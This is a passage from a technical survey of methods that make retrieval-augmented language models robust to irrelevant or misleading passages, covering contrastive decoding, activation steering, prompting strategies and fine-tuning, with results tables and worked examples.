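Researchers call this early exit. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, used it to watch LLaMA 7B write that Wole Soyinka won the Nobel Prize in 1986. The predictions for the name and the year were still changing in the last few layers, while those for words like "was" and "the" had settled by the middle. They concluded that the late layers add factual knowledge, so their decoder, DoLa, favours tokens whose probability rises there:

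$$q(y) \propto \frac{p_N(y)}{p_M(y)}$$

Here $N$ is the final layer. At each token, DoLa sets $M$ to the earlier layer whose prediction has the highest JSD from the final layer's. It also applies the plausibility filter from the original contrastive decoding method.

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Washington State. In this hypothetical example, a middle layer gives Seattle a probability of 0.50 and Olympia 0.05, and the final layer gives them 0.45 and 0.35. Ordinary decoding would choose Seattle, but DoLa would choose Olympia because its probability rose sevenfold between the two layers while Seattle's fell slightly.

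DoLa was designed for answering from memory, and Chuang and colleagues did not test it with irrelevant or misleading passages. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, it raised a combined score for truth and informativeness by 12 to 17 points across four sizes of LLaMA. But Gema, Jin and colleagues (2024) found in *DeCoRe* that DoLa slightly lowered the same score on a newer model, the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, from 44.6 to 43.7 or 43.5 depending on which layers it could choose from.

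### CLeHe: choosing a layer for the no-context prediction

CLeHe builds on LeEns, which reads each document separately and gives more weight to low-entropy predictions. Writing $p_{ens}$ for that combined prediction, CLeHe contrasts it with a no-context prediction taken from layer $l^*$:

$$\log q(y) = (1+\beta)\log p_{ens}(y) - \beta \log p_{mem,\,l^*}(y) + \text{constant}$$

CLeHe uses CAD's formula, with β as the contrast strength, but takes the no-context prediction from a layer $l^*$ that need not be the last. At each token, $l^*$ is the layer whose no-context prediction has the highest entropy, chosen from the upper half of the layers in the 32-layer models and from the last ten layers in Llama 2 13B.

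Qiu and colleagues avoid the last layer because dividing by its very small probabilities can inflate a token's score. In their example, the documents make "Washington", "New York" and "Columbia" all plausible, but the last layer without documents gives "Columbia" almost no probability, so the contrast wrongly promotes it. As a hypothetical case, if the documents give "Washington" 0.5 and "Columbia" 0.2, and the last layer without them gives 0.4 and 0.001, then at β = 0.25 "Columbia" wins with a weight of 0.75 to 0.53. If a less certain layer gives 0.1 and 0.02 instead, "Washington" wins by 0.75 to 0.36.

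Qiu and colleagues compared this choice with two others. One always uses the last layer, as CAD does. The other adapts DoLa's rule and uses the layer with the highest JSD from the with-context prediction. The table gives exact match averaged over NQ, TriviaQA and WebQ (questions drawn from Google's search suggestions), with five documents per question.

| Model | LeEns, no contrast | Last layer | Highest JSD | Highest entropy (CLeHe) |
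|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 35.9 | 38.9 | 45.6 | 47.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 48.2 | 49.3 | 21.1 | 49.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 58.0 | 56.4 | 57.9 | 58.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 61.9 | 62.0 | 61.9 | 61.8 |

The only large gain is on Llama 2 7B, the weakest model, and that comparison changes both the layer and the strength of the contrast. CLeHe and the JSD rule used β = 5 on that model, while the last-layer version used β = 0.25. Qiu and colleagues had found that a stronger contrast with the last layer severely lowered accuracy. Reading the documents separately did not contribute to the gain, since the same contrast applied to an ordinary joined prompt averaged 49.7, slightly more than CLeHe.

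The JSD rule cut accuracy by more than half on Llama 2 13B, and it also did badly on that model with a joined prompt. Qiu and colleagues call the rule unstable but don't explain the drop. The entropy rule matched the last-layer version on this model because the last layer usually had the highest entropy. The contrast made almost no difference on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, probably because these models already follow their documents.

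The tests covered irrelevant distractors and ordinary search results, but not deliberately false passages. CLeHe shifts the output away from what the model memorized in training, so it should strengthen a false answer from a retrieved passage, as CAD does.

### Layer Fused Decoding: adding the middle layer

DoLa divides the final layer's prediction by a middle layer's, whereas Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025) multiply the two in *LFD* because they think the late layers can replace a correct answer from the retrieved text with a wrong one from memory.

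Sun and colleagues deleted the part of a passage that contains the answer and measured how much each layer's output changed. In Llama 2 7B, the deletion made little difference in layers 1 to 14, but the difference grew in layers 15 to 26 and shrank again in layers 27 to 32. Three other models showed the same pattern. They interpret this to mean that early layers process nearby words, middle layers take in the retrieved text, and late layers draw on memory.

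Layer Fused Decoding (LFD) tries to find a layer where the text has arrived but memory has not yet taken over. For each candidate in the upper half of the model, it applies $W$ to the vectors entering and leaving the feed-forward network, and measures the JSD between the two predictions. A low value means that this network, where much of the memory is stored, changed little. LFD picks the layer $i$ with the lowest value and computes

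$$q(y) \propto p_i(y)\,p_N(y)$$

after filtering out tokens that the middle layer considers too unlikely.

The table shows accuracy averaged over NQ, RGB, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA. RGB is a benchmark for retrieval-augmented models, and 2WikiMultihopQA resembles HotpotQA. Every prompt contained the supporting passage.

| Model | Greedy | DoLa | LFD, random layer | LFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 54.5 | 52.7 | 55.3 | 56.7 |
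| Mistral 7B | 65.7 | 65.5 | 67.4 | 68.7 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.9 | 36.7 | 46.8 | 56.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 74.7 | 73.8 | 75.5 | 75.7 |

LFD improved accuracy on all four models, but Qwen3 8B, the newest, gained only a point, and using a random layer produced most of that gain. The choice of layer mattered far more on DeepSeek 7B, where using a random layer lowered accuracy.

Sun and colleagues also added up to 12 irrelevant documents to the prompt. LFD remained more accurate than greedy decoding, but it did not make Mistral 7B less sensitive to the noise. With 12 documents added, the model's accuracy on NQ fell from 63.6 to 59.4 under LFD and from 61.3 to 58.1 under greedy decoding. Llama 2 7B became more accurate with the added documents under both decoders, an odd effect that had prompted the study.

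The LFD experiments did not include misleading passages. In the Lyon example, the final layer gives Paris a probability of 0.3 and Lyon 0.7. If a middle layer gives Lyon 0.8, LFD raises Lyon's probability to 0.90.

The account of the late layers may also be incomplete. DoLa amplifies what those layers add, so if they mainly replaced the passage's answer with one from memory, DoLa should make a model follow altered passages less. In Gema and colleagues' tests on NQ-Swap, the rate at which two Llama 3 models gave the passage's false answer changed by less than a percentage point with DoLa, though its filter and choice of layer could be hiding an effect.

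### DeCoRe: disabling the heads that copy

Some attention heads specialize in copying words from earlier in the prompt. Researchers find these retrieval heads by hiding a sentence in a long text, asking the model about it, and counting how often each head attends to the word that the model is copying. DeCoRe, Gema and colleagues' method, sets the output of the top-scoring heads to zero, which leaves a version of the model that can still see the passage but is bad at using it. It then contrasts the intact model with the impaired one:

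$$q(y) \propto p_{ctx}(y)^{1+\alpha}\,p_{masked}(y)^{-\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = H_{ctx}$$

DeCoRe uses the impaired model's prediction where CAD uses the no-context prediction. It sets the contrast strength α to the entropy of the intact model's prediction, so it contrasts most when the model is least sure. ACD instead moves towards the model's memory in that situation.

The table compares DeCoRe with CAD on instruction-tuned Llama 3 models. Each NQ question came with one supporting document, and a reply counted as correct if it contained the expected answer.

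| Test | 8B, greedy | 8B, CAD | 8B, DeCoRe | 70B, greedy | 70B, CAD | 70B, DeCoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 69.7 | 69.8 | 70.7 | 71.1 | 71.8 | 72.7 |
| NQ-Swap | 60.6 | 74.2 | 66.1 | 76.1 | 84.7 | 79.8 |
| XSum, factual consistency | 47.6 | 67.2 | 66.1 | 61.3 | 65.6 | 65.5 |

DeCoRe gained about a point when the document was correct. It gained more on questions that need several documents when the model wrote out its reasoning first, raising the 8B model's score on Musique from 69.8 to 74.5, compared with 73.0 for CAD. Masking heads can also be done without a passage, but it barely changed closed-book accuracy on TriviaQA and PopQA.

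DeCoRe's gain of 4 to 5 points on the misleading passages of NQ-Swap is a loss of factual accuracy. The Lyon example shows how this happens. Suppose the impaired model gives Paris a probability of 0.6 and Lyon 0.4, while the intact model gives Paris 0.3 and Lyon 0.7. The intact model's prediction has an entropy of 0.61 (using natural logarithms), and DeCoRe raises Lyon's probability from 0.7 to 0.83. Gema and colleagues did not test irrelevant passages separately.

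DeCoRe masks the same heads throughout an answer, whereas *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) identifies the active heads at each token. If the active heads do change that often, masking a fixed set will sometimes disable the wrong ones.

### OpenDecoder: relevance scores in the attention calculation

A search system scores every document for relevance, but an ordinary prompt leaves those scores out. Mo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenDecoder*, feed them into the model's attention. Normally, an attention head computes a raw score $a_j$ for each earlier token $j$ and turns these scores into weights with softmax. OpenDecoder first multiplies each raw score by a relevance value $s_j$:

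$$\text{weight}_j = \frac{e^{s_j a_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k a_k}}$$

Each token in a document gets a value equal to the document's relevance divided by the highest relevance of any document. Tokens in the question and instructions get a value of 1. A document's relevance combines the retriever's similarity score with two half-weighted scores, one from a language model that ranks documents and one from a model that predicts how well the search worked.

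Multiplying a token's raw attention score by a relevance value between 0 and 1 moves the score towards zero, which lowers positive scores but raises negative ones. If a token in a good document and one in a distractor both have a raw score of 4, and their relevance values are 1 and 0.5, the distractor token's score falls to 2 and it gets 14% as much attention as the other token. If both raw scores are −4, the distractor token's score rises to −2 and it gets about seven times as much attention as the other token.

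The model therefore has to learn to use the altered attention. Mo and colleagues fine-tune it on questions from NQ and HotpotQA, each with ten documents. They keep the top five results, replace the others with three less relevant documents and two irrelevant ones, and shuffle the order so the model can't rely on position.

The scores are exact-match results for Qwen2.5 3B, averaged over five question sets. The model was tested with the top ten search results, with the same noisy mixture as in training, and with ten irrelevant documents. RbFT, a competing method, trains the model to recognize and handle bad passages without changing its attention.

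| Method | Search results | Half replaced | All irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 29.2 | 28.5 | 12.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 28.2 | 28.1 | 20.7 |
| RbFT | 31.3 | 28.7 | 21.9 |
| OpenDecoder | 32.0 | 30.8 | 23.9 |

OpenDecoder's lead over RbFT grows from 0.7 points on ordinary results to about 2 points in the noisier tests. Mo and colleagues also report F1, which gives partial credit for shared words. The F1 gain over the model without fine-tuning looks much larger, at 17 points on ordinary results, but most of that difference probably comes from shorter answers. The model without fine-tuning scores higher on exact match than on F1, which is possible only if long replies that contain the answer count as exact matches, while their extra words lower F1.

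Mo and colleagues suggest that when every document is irrelevant, low relevance scores make the model rely on the question and its own memory. The printed formula can't fully do this because it divides by the highest score, which always gives the best document a value of 1, however poor it is. In their ablation, adding relevance scores to ordinary fine-tuning raised average F1 from 22.8 to 25.7 when all documents were irrelevant, but the reason is unclear from the formula.

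All of these tests used irrelevant passages, not misleading ones. A planted page that ranks first would get the highest relevance value, so OpenDecoder would not reduce the model's attention to it.

### A direction that controls reliance on the text

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, did test resistance to misleading passages. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey an instruction either to follow or to ignore a false context, such as a claim that London is the capital of France. Layers 12 to 16 turned out to encode which source to use, and later layers then retrieved the answer. They found a single direction $u$ in the vector after layer 16 that carries this choice, and control it by replacing the vector's component along $u$:

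$$h' = h - (u \cdot h)\,u + c\,u$$

With no instruction in the prompt, setting $c$ to 6 makes the model answer London, and setting it to −6 makes it answer Paris. A question counted as correct only if both settings gave the intended answer. The fine-tuned model scored 83% this way, compared with 95% with the written instruction. The same direction gave 73% on the ordinary instruction-tuned model, which had never trained on the task, and similar directions exist in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B.

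These results show that the true answer can remain available inside a model while it repeats a false one, at least for facts it has learned well. But *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) reports that copying from the text is easier to induce than recall from memory. Individual heads are less dependable controls because, according to *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), earlier research found that heads that promote the text and heads that promote memory can swap roles when the conflict between the two sources changes slightly.

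*Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026) applies a direction learned from factual conflicts to retrieval tasks with false, outdated and partly irrelevant passages. A model succeeds on these tasks by using the supplied evidence, so the tests again measure faithfulness. The value of $c$ has to be set from outside the model, like IGD's setting for the user's purpose. Minder and colleagues leave to future work how a model could set $c$ itself.

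## Prompting as an alternative to changed decoding

Changing how a model decodes requires access to its token scores, and steering its layers requires access to its weights, but prompting requires neither. A prompt can specify how much the model should rely on the retrieved text, or instruct it to compare its sources in writing before it answers.

### Telling the model what to trust

A strict prompt tells the model to answer only from the passage, while a sceptical prompt warns that the passage may be wrong and asks for the true answer. Jeripity Venkata used a blunt sceptical prompt that told models to use their own knowledge and "not the document". It worked about equally well on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash; Gemini followed the false sentence 11.8% of the time. It worked less well on obscure facts. DeepSeek V3 followed the false sentence for 76.5% of those, compared with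 39.4% of the best-known ones. Every document was false, so we don't know how often this prompt would make a model ignore a correct one.

He also had the models answer closed-book first, then gave them the false sentence in the next message, presented as a new source that disagreed. GPT-5.5 then repeated the falsehood 84.0% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 85.1%, compared with over 98% when the sentence came with the question. Committing to an answer first helps, but far less than a direct instruction.

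The warning that Jin and colleagues used in IGD's truth mode was milder and let the model use the passage. Qwen2.5 14B answered 91.5% of NQ-Swap questions correctly without a passage, but only 42.0% with a misleading passage and this warning. On CounterFact, its accuracy fell from 92.8% to 36.0%. The warning helped somewhat, because the same model gave the false answer to every CounterFact question under a strict prompt, but most of the loss in accuracy remained.

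Getting a model to follow the passage with a strict prompt is easier, since models tend to follow it anyway. Under a strict prompt, all five of Jin and colleagues' models followed the passage on at least 96% of CounterFact questions, which left almost no room for a decoder to improve the results. On NQ-Swap, they did so only 50% to 63% of the time.

### Notes and comparisons

Other prompts make the model examine the passages before it answers. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Note*, give it these instructions:

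1. Read the question and five Wikipedia passages.
2. Write notes on the key points.
3. Discuss how relevant the passages are to the question.
4. If some are relevant, answer briefly from them.
5. If none is, answer without them.

One question was when the United States last hosted the Summer Olympics. A model that wrote no notes answered 2016, because one passage described Chicago's bid for that year's games. A model that wrote notes recorded that the passage didn't mention whether the bid had succeeded, and took the right answer, 1996, from another passage.

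With GPT-4, the notes raised average accuracy on three question sets from 63.1% to 65.7%, compared with 64.4% when the model was simply asked to think step by step. The largest gain was on TriviaQA, where retrieval had lowered accuracy from 74.2% to 70.6% and the notes raised it to 74.6%. The paper's better-known gain of 7.9 points on wholly irrelevant passages comes from a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, not from prompting. Under the instructions, the model checks passages only for relevance. A passage claiming that Lyon is the capital of France is relevant, so a model following step 4 would answer Lyon.

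*Astute RAG* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) has the model compare retrieved documents with its own memory. The model first writes a short document on the question, or replies "I don't know". The system adds this document to the retrieved ones and labels each as memory or retrieval. The model then merges documents that agree, separates those that conflict, drops irrelevant ones and lists the document numbers behind each group. Finally, it proposes an answer for each group with a confidence rating, and picks one.

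When asked who plays David in *Alvin and the Chipmunks*, the model wrote from memory that it was Zachary Levi. Four retrieved documents named Jason Lee, and one appeared to support Levi. The model gave Lee a confidence of 95% and Levi 25%, and correctly answered Lee.

The tests used ten Google results per question, including any errors they contained. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 54.5% without retrieval, 55.5% with an ordinary prompt and 61.7% with Astute RAG. RobustRAG's keyword version scored 56.5%. When the model's answers with and without retrieval conflicted and one of them was right, Astute RAG chose the right one about 80% of the time. The answer without retrieval was right in 47% of these conflicts, so always trusting the same source would have been right only about half the time. The gain was smaller with Mistral Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, whose score rose from 48.3% to 51.3%.

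Removing the source labels lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's score only slightly, from 59.2% to 58.6%. Most of the gain seems to come from including the memory document, because filtering irrelevant text out of the combined set was enough to reach 57.9%, compared with 53.7% for ordinary retrieval.

### Self-rated confidence

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, compared two ways of choosing between a model's closed-book answer and the passage's answer. In one, self-guided confidence reasoning (SCR), the model makes the choice. The implicit version of SCR warns the model that the passage may be wrong, puts the passage after the question, and asks only for a final answer. In pilot tests, models relied more on memory when the passage came after the question. In the explicit version, the model answers once from memory and once from the passage, explains how sure it is of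 the first answer, checks the passage against the facts it recalled, and then decides.

In rule-based confidence reasoning (RCR), the model supplies both answers and a fixed rule chooses. Three of the rules are:

- **Internal evaluation:** ask the model whether its closed-book answer is correct, and keep that answer if it replies yes.
- **Context evaluation:** ask the model whether the passage is correct, and use the passage's answer if it replies yes.
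- **Internal confidence:** keep the closed-book answer if its probability is above a threshold, such as 0.5.

Huang and colleagues asked every question twice, once with a correct passage and once with a false one, and averaged the two accuracies. With GPT-4o mini, an ordinary prompt scored 51.7%, the best rule (internal confidence) scored 66.9%, and explicit SCR scored 69.5%. Choosing perfectly between the two answers would have scored 79.5%. With Llama 3 8B, the same rule beat explicit SCR, 58.7% to 53.5%, and an ordinary prompt scored 51.0%.

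Some of the false passages were real Reddit posts in which people had made mistakes. When given these posts, GPT-4o mini answered 12.5% of multiple-choice questions correctly with an ordinary prompt and 79.0% with implicit SCR. When the passages were correct, implicit SCR lowered its accuracy from 96.0% to 91.5%.

One of Llama 3 8B's failures shows why a weaker model may do better with a fixed rule. The question was which city had Richard Daley as mayor for 21 years, and the false passage named Philadelphia. The model correctly recalled that Daley was mayor of Chicago from 1955 to 1976, which is 21 years, but it chose Philadelphia because the passage gave specific details about his time there.

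### Debate between copies of one model

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduces MADAM-RAG, which gives each document to a separate copy of the model, called an agent. Each agent answers from its own document and explains its answer. Another copy, the aggregator, receives these replies, lists every answer it judges correct and explains its selection. The agents then receive this summary and may revise their answers. The debate ends after three rounds, or sooner if no agent changes its answer.

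This design allows for questions with more than one right answer. Asked when Michael Jordan was born, the system should return 1963 for the basketball player and 1956 for the computer scientist, but reject a document that falsely gives 1998 for the player. The debate can't always establish which date is false. Here, the documents are evenly split on the player, with one giving 1963 and one giving 1998. The model most likely rejects 1998 because it learned the true date in training, and it would not have that knowledge about an obscure person.

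MADAM-RAG was most useful when documents contradicted each other on a question with one right answer. On a subset of FaithEval with such contradictions, Llama 3.3 70B scored 27.3% with the documents joined in one prompt, 37.1% with Astute RAG and 43.1% with MADAM-RAG. On RAMDocs, a new dataset that mixes ambiguous questions with false and irrelevant documents, the three methods scored 32.6%, 31.8% and 34.4%, respectively. A response counted as correct only if it included every right answer and no false one. In another test with two right answers, each supported by one document, all three methods got worse as the number of false documents rose to three, though MADAM-RAG stayed ahead.

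### Direct comparisons with decoding

Lee and colleagues compared a strict prompt with CAD on their six instruction-tuned models. The first column counts following a false passage as success.

| Method | Counterfactual passages | Ordinary passages | Correct answers lost on ordinary passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 60.3 | 74.7 | n/a |
| Strict prompt | 62.5 | 74.6 | 3.7% |
| CAD | 68.1 | 72.6 | 12.2% |
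| Strict prompt and CAD | 69.9 | 71.1 | 15.8% |

The strict prompt gained 2.2 points with almost no downside, and CAD gained 7.8. Together they gained 9.6, nearly the sum of the two, so they seem to help mostly with different questions. Their harms also added up, to a loss of 3.6 points on ordinary passages.

AoR keeps part of its advantage without any change to the decoder. When Lee and colleagues replaced its contrastive repairs with new samples from a strict prompt, its overall average fell by at least 3 points but stayed above that of every other method in their comparison. For short free-form answers, this version needs only the model's text output and string matching.

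Jin and colleagues tested the opposite goal, giving a true answer despite a false passage. This table shows averages for their three question sets with correct passages and their three with misleading ones.

| Method | Qwen2.5 14B, correct | Qwen2.5 14B, misleading | Qwen3 32B, correct | Qwen3 32B, misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No passage | 44.7 | 81.8 | 43.3 | 70.3 |
| Sceptical prompt | 86.2 | 30.0 | 84.7 | 17.3 |
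| RCR, internal evaluation | 70.1 | 56.9 | 60.2 | 64.0 |
| RCR, context evaluation | 68.0 | 51.2 | 77.3 | 29.8 |
| RCR, internal confidence | 59.9 | 70.1 | 53.6 | 66.3 |
| MADAM-RAG | 63.4 | 55.9 | 70.4 | 59.6 |
| IGD | 81.4 | 73.9 | 82.3 | 65.7 |

IGD's main advantage over the internal-confidence rule is on correct passages. With Qwen3 32B, the rule resisted misleading passages just as well but scored 29 points lower when the passage was right. The rule discards the passage whenever the model is confident, and models are often confidently wrong. The worst losses were on SQuAD, where people wrote the questions about particular paragraphs. The rule cut Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy there from 94.2% to 49.2%. IGD overrides the passage outright only under stricter conditions, and otherwise makes a partial correction.

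MADAM-RAG also lost accuracy on correct passages. Only one document in each of these prompts was sure to contain the answer, so the agent given that document may have been outnumbered by agents given distractors.

The table omits explicit SCR because its scores in this test are hard to believe. With Llama 3 8B, it answered fewer than 10% of questions correctly on each set with correct passages, while Huang and colleagues reported 66% to 87% for the same model and method with correct passages. The scoring probably failed to extract the final answer from the model's long reasoning. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether IGD beats SCR. It also covers only open models of up to 32 billion parameters, which leaves out models like GPT-4o, on which SCR beat the fixed rules.

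### Do reasoning models narrow the gap?

Reasoning models write out long chains of thought before they answer, so they could in principle carry out SCR's reasoning without a special prompt. The comparisons above don't test this, because Lee and colleagues turned off Qwen3's thinking mode and Jeripity Venkata didn't vary how much his models reasoned.

Indirect evidence is mixed. On GPT-4o mini, explicit SCR scored only 0.6 points higher on average than implicit SCR, which skips the written reasoning, but the effect varied widely. With false passages, written reasoning raised accuracy on TriviaQA from 48.0% to 71.3% but lowered it on the Reddit questions from 79.0% to 73.9%. Reasoning models can also fail badly, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did with the look-alike passages in *Lost in the Noise*, but GPT-5.4 resisted most of the false documents in *DRNoise* when it had all the records in its prompt. None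 of these results measures how much a changed decoder would add to a model that already reasons.

Combining prompting with contrastive decoding would also be awkward, because the no-context prediction is still conditioned on everything the model has written so far. If the model has already written "the document gives Lyon as the capital", both predictions will probably favour Lyon when it reaches the answer, so contrasting them will have little effect. The decoder would have to apply the contrast earlier, while the model is reasoning about the passage.

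### Where prompting does better

Prompting is often the only option for closed models, since their providers seldom expose full token scores. It may also work best on these models. Jeripity Venkata's sceptical prompt was far more effective on the three closed models he tested than on the two open ones. He did not test it against an attacker who writes text to defeat it.

Prompting also suits long answers. AoR's string match and IGD's short drafts are designed for answers that are a name, a date or a phrase. Astute RAG groups and compares whole documents, and it improved results on ASQA, whose questions need answers of several sentences. A prompted system can also report that a question has two right answers, as MADAM-RAG does, whereas IGD and AoR choose one.

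The written comparison also lets a reader check the answer. In the *Alvin and the Chipmunks* example, the output lists which documents support Jason Lee, so the reader can open them. Even the wrong answer about Richard Daley includes the dates that disprove it. Astute RAG's confidence ratings deserve less trust. A judge model approved 95% of them, but it checked only whether they matched the grouped documents, not whether those documents were true.

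## Training models to withstand bad retrieval

Prompting and decoding leave a model's weights alone. Training changes them, so that the model copes better with bad passages under an ordinary prompt and ordinary decoding. Each training example has a question, one or more passages and a target answer. The standard loss is low when the model gives the target's tokens $y_1, \ldots, y_T$ a high probability:

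$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid \text{passages, question, } y_{<t})$$

With the false passage about France in its context, the model gives Paris a probability of 0.3 and Lyon 0.7. The trainer's choice of target answer determines what the model learns from this example. If the target is Paris, the loss is 1.20 (using natural logarithms) and training makes Paris more likely, but if the target is Lyon, the loss is 0.36 and the same procedure makes the model follow the passage even more closely.

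When the retrieved passage is irrelevant, the training target is usually still the right answer, which the model must supply from memory. If the model doesn't know the answer, training on that example teaches it to state things it has no basis for, and "I don't know" would be a better target. When the passage is false, the right target depends on whether users need accurate answers or answers faithful to the passage.

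### Mixing useful and useless passages

The simplest method is RetRobust, which Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*. They noticed that Llama 2 13B correctly named the actor who plays Jason on *General Hospital*, but got it wrong when given a passage about Jason Gerhardt, an actor who played a character called Cooper. RetRobust trains the model to give the right answer to each question when shown one passage, which is equally likely to be the top Google result, a low-ranked result or the top result for another question.

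A thousand NQ questions were enough for training, which took at most three and a half hours on one GPU. Yoran and colleagues dropped questions that GPT-3 could not answer, to avoid teaching the model to make up answers. But GPT-3 is much larger than Llama 2 13B, the model they trained, so Llama 2 may still have been unable to answer some of the remaining questions.

These are exact-match scores on NQ.

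| Llama 2 13B | No passage | Top result | Low-ranked result | Random passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with examples, not fine-tuned | 29.6 | 40.6 | 31.0 | 22.0 |
| Fine-tuned without passages | 34.1 | 42.8 | 37.0 | 31.1 |
| Fine-tuned with top results only | n/a | 46.3 | 38.2 | 31.4 |
| RetRobust | n/a | 45.7 | 37.9 | 33.8 |

Fine-tuning helped even without passages, so not all of RetRobust's lead over the prompted model is due to robustness. The last column shows the effect of the mixture. With a random passage, RetRobust scores within 0.3 points of the closed-book score of 34.1. On two datasets of multi-step questions, 2WikiMultihopQA and StrategyQA, training on the mixture beat training on top results by 4.1 and 3.0 points when the passages were random, and the two were about equal when the passages were top results.

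Yoran and colleagues also tried a filter that needs no change to the model. A small entailment model checks whether the passage supports the answer, and if not, the system returns the closed-book answer. This brought the prompted model's score with random passages back up to 29.4. But with the top retrieved passages on 2WikiMultihopQA, the filter cut F1 from 53.1 to 39.0 because it rejected many useful passages.

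### Training on the hardest version of each question

In *Enhancing Noise Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with Adaptive Adversarial Training*, Fang, Bai and colleagues (2024) deliberately included false passages in training, which RetRobust doesn't do. Their method, RAAT, prepares four prompts for each question. One has only a correct passage. The other three add, respectively, an off-topic passage, a similar passage without the answer, and a false passage made by replacing the answer in a correct one with another name. The target is the right answer in all four.

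At each step, RAAT computes the loss on all four prompts and trains on the largest, plus a penalty for uneven performance:

$$L_{ada} = L_{max} + 0.1\,(L_{max} - L_{min})^2$$

Suppose the losses are 0.2 with the correct passage alone, 0.3 with the off-topic one added, 0.9 with the look-alike and 1.4 with the false one. Then $L_{ada}$ is 1.4 + 0.1 × (1.4 − 0.2)², or about 1.54. As a side effect, the model can also reduce the penalty by doing worse on the easiest prompt, though in this example the pressure to do so is about a fifth as strong as the pressure to improve on the hardest. A second loss trains the model to classify the kind of bad passage it has been given.

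Fang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on 4,500 questions from NQ, TriviaQA and WebQ. The table shows exact-match scores averaged over the three datasets.

| Training | Correct passage only | Off-topic added | Look-alike added | False added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.8 | 42.9 | 39.7 | 38.4 |
| Correct passages only | 74.0 | 72.7 | 66.3 | 65.4 |
| RetRobust | 73.8 | 73.0 | 68.3 | 68.4 |
| All four prompts, ordinary loss | 80.2 | 81.2 | 78.3 | 79.2 |
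| RAAT | 83.1 | 82.7 | 81.0 | 82.1 |

Most of the improvement comes from training the model on all four prompts. RAAT's special losses add 2.5 points on average. Scores also rose from 74 to 80 when the prompt contained only a correct passage, so some of the gain may come from training on four times as many examples rather than from their variety.

The last column also shows how well training transfers to an unfamiliar kind of noise. Adding a false passage lowered the untrained model's score by 13.4 points and that of the model trained on correct passages by 8.6. RetRobust's score dropped by 5.4 points, although it was trained only on ordinary search results and random passages, so its training seems to transfer partly to false passages. RAAT, which was trained on false passages, dropped by only 1 point.

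Two features of the test weaken this evidence of resistance. Every test prompt included a correct passage, so the model never had to reject a false one from memory alone. The same name-swapping procedure also produced the false passages in both training and testing, so the model may have learned to notice names that don't fit their surroundings, a flaw that a planted page written from scratch would not have.

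### Does the recipe matter?

RAAT's advantage disappears with ordinary search results. In *Revisiting Robust RAG*, Ding, Tao and colleagues (2025) trained the same models with several methods, including IRM, which penalizes the model when its loss varies between retrieval conditions. They tested the models on the top five search results and averaged exact-match scores over NQ, TriviaQA, HotpotQA and WebQ.

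| Passages or method used in training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 2.2 | 34.8 |
| Top search result | 41.7 | 49.2 |
| Random search result | 41.1 | 48.3 |
| Passage for another question | 39.8 | 45.9 |
| RetRobust | 40.7 | 47.8 |
| RAAT | 40.6 | 44.3 |
| IRM | 46.7 | 46.9 |

IRM clearly helped Llama 2 7B. On Llama 3 8B, using the top search result did best, and RAAT came almost 5 points behind. Random search results also transferred well, performing about the same as IRM on the other three datasets when models were trained only on HotpotQA.

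In the fourth row, training on passages fetched for other questions raised Llama 3 8B's exact match by 11 points. Such passages can't teach a model how to use evidence, so much of the gain in exact match must have another source, probably that the model learns to give short answers in the expected form. Llama 2 7B's scores before fine-tuning, 2.2 in exact match and 14.1 in F1, also suggest this.

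Ding and colleagues conclude that complicated training matters less as models improve. Their experiments support this for the noise in ordinary search results, but they didn't test deliberately false passages. The stronger models in their main comparison, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, are also now old.

### Why attention may struggle to filter noise

More recently, *Tackling the Inherent Difficulty of Noise Filtering in RAG* (Liu, Lin and Liu, 2026) proposed changing the attention calculation instead of the training data. It gives the example of the text "Alice and Bob are running, Bob is exhausted" and the question "How does Bob feel?" To identify "exhausted" as relevant, a model must connect the word with both its subject, Bob, and the question. Attention compares tokens only two at a time, so the model has to gather some of this information into one token before comparing that token with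 another.

Liu and colleagues adapt an earlier proof to show that a single attention layer cannot filter out noise in long inputs unless its capacity grows almost in proportion to input length. They only conjecture that the limit also applies to networks with many layers. They accept that a large language model should have enough capacity, so this part of the argument mainly explains why small retrievers let noise through.

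Liu and colleagues' second argument concerns fine-tuning. A raw attention score between tokens $i$ and $j$ is $x_i^\top W x_j$, and fine-tuning adds $x_i^\top \Delta W x_j$. This addition must be much lower for irrelevant tokens than for relevant ones to filter noise, and nearly the same for all relevant tokens to preserve the attention among them. If those attention weights may change by at most 1%, the additions for relevant tokens can differ by only about 0.01. The second requirement matters only if the original attention pattern was worth keeping, and fine-tuning might find a better one. Liu and colleagues reply that a model with limited capacity filters and reasons less well when it must do both at once.

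Their remedy passes the addition $x$ through a function that is steep near zero and then levels off:

$$g(x) = \begin{cases} \max(\xi\tanh x,\; x) & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ \min(\xi\tanh x,\; x) & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases}$$

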